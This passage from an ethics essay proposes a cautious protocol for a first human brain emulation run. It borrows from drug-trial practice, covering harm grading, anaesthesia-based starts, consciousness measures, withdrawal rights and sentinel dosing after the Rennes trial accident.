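The most cautious first step is to run nothing. Using only the stored scan and model, a team can look for missing connections, check that the balance of excitatory and inhibitory synapses is normal, and test each type of neuron model against recordings of real cells. It can also calculate whether small disturbances in the network would die away or grow, which would reveal some models that are bound to have seizures. No mainstream view implies that stored data feels anything. But offline work can turn into a run without anyone deciding that it should, because modellers fit connection strengths by trial and error and each attempt is a run. A protocol should count any advance of the whole network through time, even by one step, as a run. The stored model also needs protection as strict as a patient's records, because anyone who takes a copy can run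 it without review.

Isolated circuits come next. A good one to start with is the small group of brainstem neurons that sets the rhythm of breathing. These neurons keep their rhythm in slices of rodent tissue, so modellers know what a correct result looks like. A patch of cerebellum would also be fairly safe, because consciousness doesn't seem to need it. The circuits that matter most for safety, such as those for pain and fear, are also the most likely to suffer on their own, if isolated circuits can suffer at all. Parameter fitting adds to this risk, because a team might run the same circuit a million times. Even if every part of a brain passes its tests, the whole can still fail when it runs.

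Running the whole emulated brain for a fraction of a second would show whether it goes straight into a seizure and whether cells fire at normal rates. The run would probably be too short for slow harms to develop. But an emulation that starts awake might have its first experience during the burst of firing that occurs as simulated networks settle. Operators would repeat the run after each repair, so a few hundred such moments could occur before the software worked.

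The remaining option is to start the whole brain in simulated deep anaesthesia and wake it gradually. Propofol, a common anaesthetic, works mainly by strengthening currents through the brain's main inhibitory receptor. In an emulation, operators could strengthen those currents everywhere by the same amount. As the dose rises, a real brain's activity slows into large waves and then alternates between short bursts and near silence. The operators would start the emulation in that deepest state, check that its activity matched the pattern, and lower the simulated concentration step by step. If the donor's EEG had been recorded during an operation, they could also check that each concentration had the same effect on the emulation as on the donor.

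Researchers would learn far more from a run under simulated anaesthesia than from a moment of waking activity, because the run could last for minutes and the emulation's response to the drug would test the model. Anaesthetists also have long experience of putting people under and bringing them back. Sandberg suggested in 2014 that operators could give an emulation the equivalent of any painkiller, or block the output of its pain systems entirely. He warned that such measures work only against forms of suffering that researchers already understand.

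An emulation started under simulated anaesthesia may be less deeply anaesthetised than the settings suggest if the modellers got its inhibitory receptors wrong, because the simulated drug acts through them. Real anaesthesia doesn't always prevent awareness either. In 2017 Robert Sanders and colleagues reported a study of 260 surgical patients in which a cuff kept the muscle relaxant out of one forearm, so that a patient who was aware could still move that hand. About 5 percent squeezed when asked, although patients who respond this way rarely remember it afterwards. An emulation might likewise wake, suffer and be unable to report it later.

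People pass through a stage of excitement and confusion between deep anaesthesia and wakefulness, and anaesthetists try to keep it short. Lowering the drug in small steps would keep the emulation in that stage for longer, so waking it slowly isn't necessarily gentler. A better plan might be to lower the drug slowly while the emulation is deeply unconscious, stop and check the pattern, and then cross the middle range quickly. Tests on emulated mice could show whether this works, and here the animal evidence would be fairly strong, because anaesthetics act on much the same receptors in mice and people.

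A sensible order would be offline checks, a one-millisecond run under the simulated anaesthetic, isolated circuits with no known role in feeling, and then the whole brain under deep anaesthesia for a few minutes. There is little reason to include a short awake run, since an anaesthetised run tests the same software for longer and with less chance of distress. No step after the offline checks is certain to be harmless, so a committee would have to decide whether anyone should start at all.

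### Metzinger's case for waiting

Metzinger thinks nobody should create conscious machines. In *Being No One* (2003) he asks readers to imagine scientists who want to breed infants with cognitive and emotional deficits to study their development. No ethics committee would approve this, and he argues that the first conscious machines would be in much the same state as these infants. Early versions of any complicated system have faults, so these machines would probably have gaps in their perception, a confused sense of themselves, and feelings they could neither understand nor act on. They would also have nobody to speak for them, and their makers might not realise they were suffering.

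In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), Metzinger called for a global moratorium until 2050 on all research that directly aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it. On his account, a system suffers if it is conscious, has a model of itself, has states that it experiences as bad, and can't recognise those states as representations in its own mind. A human emulation that worked as its donor's brain did would meet all four conditions. He worries especially that one mistake could multiply suffering very quickly, because software can be copied. He wants research into consciousness and suffering to continue during the moratorium, and its results could end the ban early, narrow it or extend it past 2050.

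The comparison with infants doesn't fit emulations very well. An engineered mind begins with no history, whereas an emulation would copy a working adult brain from a donor who could agree to the experiment and say when it should stop. If the experiment went wrong, the emulation would probably be more like an adult waking with a brain injury than an infant born with a defect. This answers part of the objection but strengthens another part, because an adult knows what they have lost, and the donor's consent doesn't bind the emulation if the emulation is a different person.

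Others object that impairment isn't the same as suffering. Many people with severe disabilities rate their lives as good, and it would be wrong to conclude that they should never have been born. This point is sound, but it is compatible with Metzinger's comparison, which concerns deliberately creating impaired subjects for research. People who adapt to a disability also usually have carers, time and a body that still mostly works, and an early emulation might have none of these.

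A moratorium might also fail. Careful teams would obey it while careless ones worked in secret or moved to a country that hadn't signed. When it ended, computers would be faster and scans better, so the first human run could be longer, faster and easier to copy than one made today. These are reasons to write the moratorium well and continue safety research during it. They are weaker reasons to go ahead, because careless teams would also exist without a moratorium and would have a more advanced field to draw on.

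The most serious difficulty with the moratorium is that it would forbid research on emulated mice if they might be conscious, because that research would knowingly risk creating artificial consciousness. This would close off much of the evidence that a first human protocol needs. Research on anaesthesia, brain injury and isolated cortex in living patients would continue, but it can't show whether a model has faults that no brain has. For human runs, a ban until 2050 might delay almost nothing, since human emulation is probably decades away. A narrower version could forbid waking a human emulation before 2050 but allow emulated animals under the rules for living ones. This would keep most of the protection that Metzinger wants for people, but he would probably object to the risk to emulated animals.

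## Recognising harm during a run and ending the run

If a committee allows a first human run, the staff need to know beforehand what would make them stop it. Drug investigators list their dose-limiting toxicities in advance because they have reasons to play down a patient's illness once it occurs. They have often spent years on the drug and want to move on to the next dose.

### How trials grade harm

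Most cancer trials use the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events, a US National Cancer Institute catalogue that describes hundreds of possible harms at up to five grades: mild, moderate, severe, life-threatening and fatal. For example, several seizures despite treatment are grade 3, and prolonged, repeated ones are grade 4. Each protocol states which grades are dose-limiting toxicities, often grade 3 or above, with exceptions such as nausea that ordinary medicine controls. The investigators also record each patient's health problems before the first dose, and judge whether the drug or the cancer caused any later ones.

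The catalogue's grades depend heavily on danger to life. Its entry for pain stops at grade 3 because pain is not itself fatal. That makes sense in a hospital, where staff can hear a patient complain and give morphine. An emulation with a stored snapshot is in little danger of dying in the ordinary sense, and unnoticed pain is the worse prospect. A scale for emulations would do better to grade how bad an event is for the emulation and whether the emulation can still report it.

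Nobody seems to have published a scale for grading harm to an emulation, so this section proposes one. Grade 1 is a change that instruments detect but that doesn't bother the emulation. Grade 2 is distress that the emulation can report and that passes within a subjective minute once staff respond. Grade 3 is severe distress, distress that doesn't pass, or any state in which the emulation can't report how it is. Grade 4 is a grade 3 event that comes back whenever anyone resumes the emulation.

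| Event | How it would show | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade that ends the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure-like activity | Large groups of neurons firing in step | Stays in one area, and the emulation still answers | Spreads widely, or the emulation stops answering | 2 |
| Pain or terror | Reports, a racing heart, fast breathing or a grimace in the simulated body, activity in pain and fear circuits | Eases within a subjective minute | Intense, or does not ease | 3 |
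| Psychosis | Voices or visions, muddled speech, fixed false beliefs | Hallucinates but knows it | Can't tell what is real, or speech falls apart | 3 |
| Loss of the means to communicate | Missing or senseless answers | Speech fails but a yes-or-no signal works | No signal works | 2 |
| Request to stop | Any words or agreed signal | Not graded | Not graded | Any request |

Any event that ends a run would count as a dose-limiting event, except a request to stop for a reason unrelated to how the emulation feels, such as wanting to see a relative before going on.

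Seizures are the easiest event to detect, because the computer holds the state of every neuron and can count how many fire within the same few milliseconds. Even small seizures call for caution, because one confined to the inner part of the temporal lobe can cause overwhelming fear in someone who stays awake throughout, whereas people usually remember nothing of a convulsion that involves the whole brain.

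Brain imaging offers some help in recognising pain. In 2013 Tor Wager and colleagues reported a pattern in brain scans that distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth in more than nine cases out of ten. No pattern for terror or despair has had comparable testing. Before the donor dies, researchers could, with the donor's consent, record how the donor's heart, voice and face respond to ordinary stress, so that staff know what alarm looks like in that person.

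Psychosis is hard to grade because the emulation's true situation sounds like a delusion. Psychiatrists ask patients whether other people can read their thoughts, whether an outside force controls what happens to them, and whether the world around them is fake. An emulation in a simulated room could correctly answer yes to all three. Staff would have to pay less attention to what it believes and more to how it reasons, including whether it can weigh evidence and follow a conversation.

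Loss of communication ends the run at grade 2 because one more failure would leave staff with no way to learn about any of the other events. Staff could ask a question every 30 subjective seconds, which is every 16 minutes of real time when the emulation runs at 1/32 speed. But Orne and Scheibe's experiment, in which volunteers were given a panic button, suggests that constant questions about one's wellbeing are themselves alarming. A gentler option would be a button that the emulation holds down in its simulated hand, like the handle a train driver has to keep pressed. The run would pause whenever the emulation let go, for any reason.

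The team that built the emulation shouldn't grade the harm. Bradley and Saad note that a company developing emulations has an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering, which is easier than preventing the suffering itself. They also mention appointing an officer to monitor and defend the emulation's interests, which they consider necessary but far from sufficient. For a short first run, an outside monitor with authority to stop it would do most of what such an officer could.

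### Access, Monitor, Prevent

These signs are useful only if an emulation's behaviour is a good guide to what it feels. *Digital Suffering* (Saad, 2023) introduces Access, Monitor, Prevent, a strategy that Saad and Adam Bradley, the philosophers who invented Emma, developed for this problem. Under this strategy, we would create advanced digital minds only if we could know what they experience, and we would then watch them and keep them out of any state that involves suffering.

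Access comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher David Chalmers. You are looking at a red apple while scientists replace your neurons one at a time with silicon chips. Each chip responds to its inputs exactly as the old neuron did, so you act and speak as before. Suppose that the finished silicon brain has a very different experience and sees the apple as green. Then the colour must change between two neighbouring stages of the replacement. If the scientists switched your brain back and forth between those stages, the apple would seem to flicker between red and green. Chalmers called this dancing qualia, qualia being the felt qualities of experience. Yet you would keep saying that it was an ordinary red apple, because every part of your brain, including the parts that notice and report changes, would still be doing the same job. Saad and Bradley find it implausible that a rational,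 attentive person could miss such a change. If they are right, the silicon brain can't have a very different experience.

They turn this into a test, which they call functional connectedness. A digital mind passes if a gradual series of such replacements, each changing no more than a tenth of the system, could link it to a normally functioning human. The laws of nature must allow the series, but nobody has to carry it out. The conclusion is weaker than functionalism. An antimatter duplicate of you would have the same organisation, but nobody could reach it by swapping parts, since matter and antimatter destroy each other on contact, so the argument implies nothing about what it feels. The argument also shows only that if the digital mind is conscious, its experiences are similar to the human's.

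If a digital mind passes the test, monitoring it for suffering is fairly simple in principle. The signs that accompany suffering in people should appear in the digital mind too, whether they are words, behaviour or patterns of neural activity. The operators can prevent suffering by shielding the digital mind from its causes or by changing how the mind processes them. They can't just delete its pain centre, because the result would no longer be connected to a normal human, and they would lose the access that the test gave them.

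Saad and Bradley consider relaxing that last rule by drawing on conditions that occur in people. In pain asymbolia, patients feel pain without finding it unpleasant. Removing pain entirely is riskier, since people born unable to feel it usually lead short lives full of injuries. But that danger hardly applies to an emulation lying in a simulated bed for two minutes, because its body can't suffer lasting damage.

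Saad and Bradley admit that the strategy rules out nearly every kind of advanced AI except whole brain emulation, and that a rule this strict may never be adopted. They also admit that it is hard to verify that a system passes, because building the series to check would create the very minds that the strategy forbids until they have passed. They hope that neuroscience and computer modelling will eventually make it possible to check without building the series. They accept that integrated information theory conflicts with the argument unless the theory's supporters adopt a particular account of how experiences cause things. An emulation on an ordinary server has no chip for each neuron, so the series has to continue until one computer does the work of all the chips. According to integrated information theory, experience could disappear at that point while the reports stayed the same. Saad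 and Bradley count this against the theory.

Critics can say that the design of the thought experiment guarantees its result. If noticing is something that neurons do, then replacing them with exact equivalents ensures that the person notices nothing, whatever happens to the experience. Someone who already thinks that experience depends on the material will accept that the experience flickers and say that the person is wrong about it. People do miss large changes in a scene, although mostly when they are attending to something else. But the argument is hard to reject, particularly for pain, because a critic has to accept that somebody could alternate between comfort and agony while sincerely and calmly reporting comfort.

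The bigger difficulty is that the first human emulation would probably fail the test. Access depends on a near-exact match to a normally functioning human, and an emulation that lacks neuromodulation or has a tenth of its synapses wrong doesn't match that closely. Bradley and Saad recognise this in their later paper, where they say that neuroscience might be unable to interpret many of Emma's states. They call the prospects for reliably preventing her suffering in that case "uncertain at best". The strategy therefore works best for accurate emulations, which need it least.

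Access, Monitor, Prevent also fits poorly with dose escalation. A phase 1 trial finds the dose limit by reaching it, so investigators expect some dose-limiting events. Access, Monitor, Prevent permits no run that would enter a state with the marks of suffering, so a single grade 2 fright would break the rule. Saad and Bradley discuss a looser version, which would allow limited suffering if the digital mind's life is worth living, the suffering benefits it in some way, and others gain too. A healthy volunteer's headache fails the second condition because it doesn't benefit the volunteer, and a first emulation might fail the first because its life might not be worth living.

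### The perturbational complexity index

Doctors already have to judge whether unresponsive patients are conscious, and the perturbational complexity index is one of their best-tested tools for doing so. *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali, Gosseries and colleagues, 2013) introduced it. A magnetic coil against the scalp sends a brief pulse into the cortex, and about 60 electrodes record the response. Software estimates where in the cortex the response arises and builds a table with a row for each place and a column for each moment from 8 to 300 milliseconds after the pulse. Each cell is 1 if the activity stands out from the background and 0 otherwise.

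The software then compresses the table, much as a computer zips a file, and adjusts for how many 1s it contains. A response that stays in one spot, or spreads as the same slow wave everywhere, compresses to a very small size and scores low. If the pulse sets off different activity in different places, the table won't compress well and the score is high.

Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, first tested the index on 150 healthy and brain-injured people who could say afterwards whether they had been conscious. A cutoff of 0.31 perfectly separated conscious from unconscious states. Scores were below it in deep sleep and under anaesthesia with propofol, midazolam or xenon. They were above it in wakefulness, dreaming and ketamine anaesthesia, and in the last two people are conscious but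 cut off from their surroundings.

The team then tested 81 patients with disorders of consciousness. The index picked out 36 of the 38 who were minimally conscious, meaning they showed slight but definite signs of awareness. Of the 43 who showed only reflexes, 9 scored above the cutoff, and Casarotto and colleagues suggest that these patients may have a capacity for consciousness that their behaviour doesn't reveal. In *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* (2020), Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues repeated the test in Moscow with the same cutoff. They detected 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients, and 4 of 11 unresponsive patients scored above the cutoff.

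Nobody can check directly whether those unresponsive patients were conscious. The Moscow team followed three of the four for six months. One became minimally conscious and two did not improve. In half of its patients, the team could stimulate only one site because of brain damage or tiredness, so it may have underestimated some scores.

For emulations, the index would be most useful when the operators believe that the emulation is not awake. During a run under simulated anaesthesia, a score above 0.31 would be a good reason to stop. Operators could deliver the pulse by directly changing the voltages of chosen neurons. To use the published cutoff, though, they would also have to simulate the scalp recording on which it is based. Researchers average the responses to many pulses given about two seconds apart, and 200 pulses take about seven subjective minutes, longer than an early run might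 last. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, an updated review from an international expert group, describes a quicker version that uses fewer electrodes and less computing, and detects minimally conscious patients almost as well (91.9 percent).

The index is much less useful once the emulation is awake, because a nightmare and a pleasant dream both score high. It also can't settle whether emulations are conscious at all. A faithful emulation would get the same score as its donor even on an ordinary computer, where integrated information theory, which the index grew out of, predicts almost no experience.

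### Tests on models of patients' brains

Researchers have started to apply similar measures to models of particular people's brains. *Nonequilibrium brain dynamics elicited as the origin of perturbative complexity* describes models of healthy people, minimally conscious patients and unresponsive patients, in which the team disturbed one of 90 brain regions at a time. On a variant of the index, the healthy models averaged 130, the minimally conscious ones 122 and the unresponsive ones 116. All the differences were statistically significant, but they were small compared with the spread within each group. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random score from a healthy person's model would be higher than one from an unresponsive patient's model only about two times in three, which is too weak a basis for a protocol to end a run.

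In 2025 a team led by Naji Alnagger of the University of Liège published a virtual drug trial, which is the nearest thing to a drug trial on emulations. According to Advanced Science News' *Digital twins allow virtual clinical trials of psychedelics for disorders of consciousness* (2026), the team built a model of each patient's brain from scans of its activity at rest and of the wiring between its regions. It checked that the models' responses to a brief simulated disturbance could distinguish wakefulness, anaesthesia and psychedelic states. It then used data from healthy people who had taken LSD or psilocybin to simulate those drugs in the patients' models.

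The simulated drugs moved the models closer to criticality, a balance between order and disorder at which a brain seems to process information best. The effect was larger for minimally conscious patients than for unresponsive ones. In the unresponsive group, the effect depended mostly on how much of the brain's wiring was intact, which suggests that damaged wiring limits what any such drug can do.

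Alnagger says that the models need improvement and that psychedelics might not improve consciousness in real patients even if they change brain dynamics in this way. The models describe whole regions, so they are far too coarse to be emulations, and few people would worry about their welfare. Designers of human runs could still use the method of checking a model against known states before trusting its behaviour in an unknown one. An emulation that responded to simulated propofol, sleep and waking as its donor did would have passed a much stricter version of this check. If the donor were an unresponsive patient, however, a simulated drug that worked would wake the emulated patient.

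### How much silence can hide

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien and colleagues, New England Journal of Medicine, 2024) gives the best evidence on how far behaviour can mislead. The study pooled data from 353 patients at six centres. Staff asked patients to perform mental tasks, such as imagining playing tennis or opening and closing a hand, while a scanner or EEG recorded whether the brain responded at the right times. Of the 241 patients who gave no visible response to commands at the bedside, 60 followed them in the recordings. Columbia University, whose researchers took part, compares the condition to complete locked-in syndrome, in which a conscious patient can't move at all.

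The true figure may be higher than one in four. The study also included 112 patients who visibly followed commands, and the recordings detected only 43 of them, missing about three in five. Some may have been too tired or distracted to keep imagining for several minutes. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a patient is unconscious.

An emulation could end up in the same position if a fault affected speech and movement but left understanding intact. Its simulated heart might beat calmly if the fault had also cut the path from the brain to the body. Its operators would have an advantage over hospital doctors, since they could read every neuron without a scanner's blur. To use it, they would need to know what the donor's brain did when obeying instructions. The donor could spend some hours in a scanner before death practising mental signals for yes, no and stop. If staff then asked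 the emulation to imagine tennis and the right pattern appeared, they would have a way to communicate with it. If no pattern appeared, they should still end the run, because it has reached grade 3 whether or not the emulation can understand them.

### Pausing, sedating, returning, storing and deleting

When an investigator stops a drug, the patient goes home, a doctor treats any lasting effects, and the patient can describe the experience at a follow-up visit. An emulation has no life outside the run, so ending the run also ends all its activity. The staff can end a run in five ways.

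| Method | What happens to the experience | What the emulation loses | Can staff undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stops at once | Contact with the outside world while paused | Yes |
| Simulated sedation | Fades, if the sedation works | A stretch of waking life | Yes |
| Return to an earlier snapshot | Stops, then resumes from the earlier state | Everything since that snapshot | Only if they kept the later state |
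| Storage | Stops | Time, perhaps decades | As long as the data, machines and money last |
| Deletion | Stops | Any future | No |

Operators should almost always pause the run first. A doctor who interrupts an infusion because of a false alarm may spoil the dose, whereas an operator who pauses an emulation loses only clock time. Software could therefore pause at the first sign of any listed event, even at grade 1, which would remove the human reaction time that makes fast runs so dangerous. Staff could then study the paused state for a week before deciding what to do. But to learn whether the distress was about to pass, they would have to resume the run, and the emulation might spend the subjective minute that grade 2 allows in terror.

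Although sedation is a poor way to stop a run, it is useful for restarting one. If staff paused a panicking emulation and later resumed it unchanged, it would still be panicking. While it is paused, they can raise the simulated anaesthetic to full strength, so that it is already sedated when it resumes and they could look for the fault in that state. This depends on the simulated anaesthetic having worked in earlier runs, and staff shouldn't try it for the first time on an emulation in distress.

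Returning an emulation to an earlier snapshot removes its memory of what went wrong. Midazolam, a drug anaesthetists use, often leaves patients with no memory of the minutes around an operation, and nobody thinks that a person has died. Losing ten minutes seems a small harm, and may be a kindness to an emulation that has just been terrified, but losing a year of friendships and work would be a serious harm. The Emma story shows how the practice could spread. The company OpenMind erases Emma's memory as a precaution even when she behaves well, and rolls her back to a rested state because letting her sleep would cost money. A protocol could allow a return only to relieve distress, and require staff to keep the later state and tell the emulation what happened.

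Bradley and Saad treat deleting an emulation as destroying a person, which in ordinary morality seriously wrongs that person unless there is an excuse such as self-defence. They don't think self-defence covers Emma, because most of the deleted versions threatened no one and the company created the danger by making her. The best excuse they find is that an emulation's existence was so bad that ending it was the lesser misfortune. But a team that offers this excuse admits that it made someone whose life was unbearable, so it can't also claim to have treated the emulation well.

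They also doubt that saving back-ups solves the problem. Each new run from a back-up may create another person, and someone still has to make sure the back-ups are never destroyed. Preserving them seems manageable for a first trial with a handful of snapshots. A stored state might fill a petabyte or more, and magnetic tape for that costs several thousand dollars. Keeping an institution going for fifty years to look after the tapes is harder. In the 1970s a cryonics vault in California ran short of money, and the bodies inside thawed.

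### Emulations that nobody can cure

Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* reports Sandberg's warning that errors in the first scans could produce emulations with brain damage, and that researchers would then owe them care. In Gizmodo's article, he adds that some might have lives not worth experiencing, or be unable to express their wishes. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* reports his argument that if we may not pull the plug on a human patient in a certain condition, we may not do it to an emulation in the same condition. Laboratories could then accumulate emulated patients that use a lot of resources, teach researchers nothing and have no realistic chance of a cure.

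The argument depends on its first step, and medicine allows more than Sandberg's wording might suggest. In 1993 Britain's highest court let doctors stop feeding Tony Bland, a young man left in a vegetative state by the Hillsborough football disaster, because the treatment no longer did him any good. Doctors in many countries may withdraw life support on similar grounds. If they may let a patient die when treatment is futile, a laboratory may surely stop running an emulation that suffers grade 4 harm whenever it is awake.

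An emulation can also be stored while it waits for a treatment, which a hospital can't do with a patient. A stored emulation doesn't suffer or need nursing, so the backlog Sandberg fears would mostly be data in storage. An emulation's brain damage may be easier to repair than a patient's, because the fault could be a wrong number in a file. The case for storing a distressed emulation is therefore strong, at least until somebody understands what went wrong.

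Deletion might still be better than storage if the emulation asked for it, calmly and with a good understanding of the alternatives, or if the laboratory can't keep the data safe. An emulation stored after a run that left it in agony will suffer again only if someone runs it, but a thief could run it for as long as he liked. Because an emulation that can still be cured loses a great deal through deletion, a committee should accept the second reason only after the laboratory has tried to find a safer keeper.

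An emulation that is stable but impaired poses a different problem. Suppose it has lost most of its speech and is bored and sometimes frightened, but enjoys music and recognises its sister. No doctor would consider withdrawing care from a person in that condition. Storing the emulation until it can be repaired might deprive it of decades with the only people it knows, who could be dead by the time it is restarted. The duty of care that Sandberg describes does seem to apply here, and it would mean paying for computing time, company and something to do for as long as the emulation wanted them. A team isn't ready to start a run until it has set aside money for this.

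### What withdrawing would mean

Participants in drug trials may leave at any time without giving a reason, and American rules add that they must be able to do so without penalty. A volunteer who leaves can go home, but an emulation that says "stop" might want the tests to end while the run continues, a pause until its family arrives, storage until someone has fixed a fault, or deletion. Staff should explain these options to the donor before the scan and to the emulation as soon as it is calm enough to understand them.

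If the only way to leave the trial is to be switched off, an emulation that hated the tests but wanted to live would have a strong reason to keep quiet, and staff would read its silence as consent. The protocol would have to guarantee any emulation that asked to leave some running time outside the trial, in the quiet room and with no tests. That might be very expensive on early hardware. A laboratory that can't afford it should tell donors so and not claim to offer a right to withdraw.

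The right to stop matters more here than in ordinary trials because consent is weaker. Bradley and Saad point out that nobody can get an emulation's consent to being created. If the process also changes its psychology, its agreement at one stage doesn't show that it would agree at the next. They think Emma can't give informed consent because the company deceives her about nearly everything. A first trial needn't deceive anyone, which removes that obstacle, but only the donor can consent to the first waking, and asking to stop is the first decision about the trial that the emulation can make for itself.

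Staff should pause an emulation when it asks, without requiring proof that it is competent, because pausing is reversible and has almost no downside even if the emulation is panicking or confused. Deletion calls for more caution. Countries that allow assisted dying generally require a patient to be competent and to repeat the request, often after a waiting period, and the same caution makes sense here. But a paused emulation can't reflect on its decision, so staff would have to run it again to confirm the request, perhaps against the wish it had expressed. A reasonable compromise is to resume it once, for a short, fixed time and in the best conditions they can arrange, and to keep it in storage if its answer is unclear.

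In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) caution that simply applying current human norms to digital minds would not always be appropriate. The human rule on withdrawal, copied word for word, would leave a large gap. Suppose an emulation asks to stop after eight minutes. Staff pause it as the rule requires, restore a snapshot from the fifth minute, and start again with a slightly different question. The restored emulation has not asked to stop. Staff could repeat this twenty times until one run reached its planned end, then report a participant who never withdrew. To prevent this, a request to stop would have to cover every earlier snapshot of the same emulation as well as the state in which it asked. Staff could use one of them again only if they first told the emulation, when it woke, that it had already asked to stop and why.

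## Sentinel runs and staggered starts

Stopping a run protects only the emulation in that run, not others that have already started with the same fault. Drug trials reduce this kind of risk by spacing out the first doses. A sentinel is the first subject of a cohort, whom investigators dose and observe alone before they dose the others. In a staggered start, they wait a set interval between subjects or small groups. Both methods limit how many people an unforeseen harm can reach before somebody notices it, but they don't make the drug safer for the first person dosed. At Northwick Park, staff started the infusions ten minutes apart, and all six men who received the drug were harmed.

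### What the European rules require

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) widened its rules on spacing doses in 2017, in what appears to be their latest version. Under its *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), one person should normally take the first dose in any cohort. If the trial includes a placebo, one person on the drug and one on placebo can start together. The investigators watch for reactions and review all the data on these first subjects before dosing anyone else. The length of the wait depends on how long the drug acts and how much is uncertain about it. EMA expects this spacing in both single-dose and repeated-dose cohorts, and a sponsor who wants to skip it has to give a scientific reason.

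Before moving to the next cohort, investigators review the results of the last cohort and all earlier ones, because a harm may appear after the decision to raise the dose. EMA gives the example of a serious event on the seventh day when the protocol requires 48 hours of safety data. A protocol may let investigators extend a review, but shortening one requires a formal amendment. In healthy volunteers, dosing must stop at once if one person has a serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or if two people in a cohort have severe reactions that fall short of serious. A serious reaction is, roughly, one that endangers life or puts someone in hospital. Investigators can't repeat a dose that triggered a rule against going higher.

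Regulators differ in how strictly they apply the sentinel rule. *The New First-in-Human EMA Guideline* (Breithaupt-Grögler, Hardman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the British regulator accepts trials without a sentinel if the sponsor justifies it, whereas the German one regularly objects when a protocol leaves it out. Waiting times between participants vary more. In *TRUE-1*, a Kenyan trial of a snakebite treatment, the protocol makes the other participants wait 24 hours after the sentinel in one cohort and 72 hours in another. In *AAV mini-dystrophin gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy*, a trial of a treatment that doctors can't remove once they have infused it, at least six weeks separated the first two participants at each dose. *Translating stem cell research to the clinic* recommends an interval long enough to show both immediate and somewhat delayed harms, based on animal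 data and how long the product stays active.

### The trial at Rennes

BIA 10-2474 was a drug from the Portuguese company Bial, which seems to have intended it mainly for nerve pain. It blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like messengers. Other companies had tested about ten similar drugs without this kind of harm. Biotrial, a research company in Rennes, France, began the first human trial in July 2015 with healthy volunteers. The fullest account is the *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016), by independent experts whom ANSM, the French medicines regulator, convened after the accident.

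In the first part of the trial, eight cohorts took single doses from 0.25 to 100 mg. Each cohort had six people on the drug and two on placebo, and one from each group took their dose before the rest. In the second part, new cohorts took a dose every day for ten days, at 2.5, 5, 10 and then 20 mg. Biotrial used no sentinels in this part and dosed everyone in a cohort at the same time. By the end of 2015, nobody in either part had been seriously harmed.

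The fifth of these cohorts started on 50 mg a day on 6 January 2016. On the evening of 10 January, after his fifth dose, one man was hospitalized in a serious condition. At eight the next morning, staff gave the other five volunteers on the drug their sixth dose without waiting for his brain scan results. *Enquête sur des incidents graves*, a report by two government inspectors (d'Autume and Duhamel, 2016), found that he had by then been in hospital for more than ten hours and that Biotrial had not asked how he was. If staff had asked, they would have learned that he had got worse in the early morning. They stopped dosing that afternoon, according to Le Quotidien du Pharmacien, a French newspaper for pharmacists.

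The man was brain-dead three days after his symptoms began. Four of the other five also fell ill. All five who fell ill had headaches, and some had trouble with balance, memory or staying conscious. Brain scans of four of them, including the man who died, showed damage and tiny bleeds in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and in the brainstem. Two of the survivors got worse for several days and still had problems with coordination and memory when they left hospital. The other two had milder symptoms and no apparent lasting effects. Later investigations traced the harm to this molecule's effects on targets other than FAAH, according to *What we have learned about the endocannabinoid system in developmental psychopathology*.

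The ANSM committee criticised the dose escalation. Animal data had suggested that blocking FAAH completely would take 10 to 40 mg, but in the volunteers 5 mg was almost enough, and nobody revised the plan to go up to 100 mg. The step from 20 to 50 mg was also proportionally the largest in the repeated-dose part, although the committee thought steps should shrink near the top. At the higher doses, blood levels of the drug rose more than in proportion to the dose. The investigators could hardly have allowed for this, because their latest blood measurements came from the 10 mg cohort. The committee was also astonished that volunteers taking a drug that acts on the brain had no cognitive tests. It recommended staggering repeated-dose cohorts in the same way as single-dose ones.

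Both reports found that the protocol complied with the rules of the time. They differ on what Biotrial thought on the night of 10 January. The committee inferred from the next morning's dosing that the company had not at first considered a link with the drug possible. D'Autume and Duhamel say that Biotrial had recognised a possible link when the man went into hospital. Either way, the protocol didn't require anyone to stop dosing. Its rule for halting escalation applied only if at least half the cohort had severe reactions, and the protocol had no rule for a single serious reaction.

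All the volunteers were in danger at once, probably because all six passed the highest total dose anyone had taken before on the same day. Before this cohort, the most anyone had taken was 200 mg, as ten doses of 20 mg. At 50 mg a day, the cohort first exceeded that total with the fifth dose, and the first man fell ill that day. If the others had started a day behind him, they would have taken only 200 mg when he fell ill. That would probably have helped, though the earlier volunteers had taken the same total over ten days. Waiting until a sentinel had finished the course would have been much safer. In *Pharmacokinetics, safety, and tolerability of fosmanogepix*, a trial of an antifungal drug, one participant on the drug and one on placebo took all seven days of doses before the rest of their cohort began. However, no interval would have protected the Rennes volunteers if the staff had still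 given the next doses at the usual hour without asking about the first man.

### One window on two clocks

For an emulation, the observation window has to be measured in subjective time, because numerical drift, unstable learning and isolation cause harm over simulated hours and days. But reviewers work in wall-clock time, and the table shows how a window of 28 subjective days affects them.

| Speed factor | Length of the window on the wall clock | Subjective time that passes if the emulation keeps running during a five-day review |
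|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.7 hours | 500 days |
| 1 | 28 days | 5 days |
| 1/32 | 2.5 years | Under 4 hours |
| 1/100 | 7.7 years | Just over 1 hour |

At 100 times real time, an observation window of 28 subjective days takes less than seven hours. It produces 672 hours of recorded experience, which a reviewer watching at normal speed for eight hours a day would need 84 days to get through. Software could select parts for review, but it would mostly catch harms that someone had thought to look for. If a sentinel at this speed fell ill in the evening and nobody checked until morning, as at Rennes, the sentinel would experience the ten-hour delay as about six weeks.

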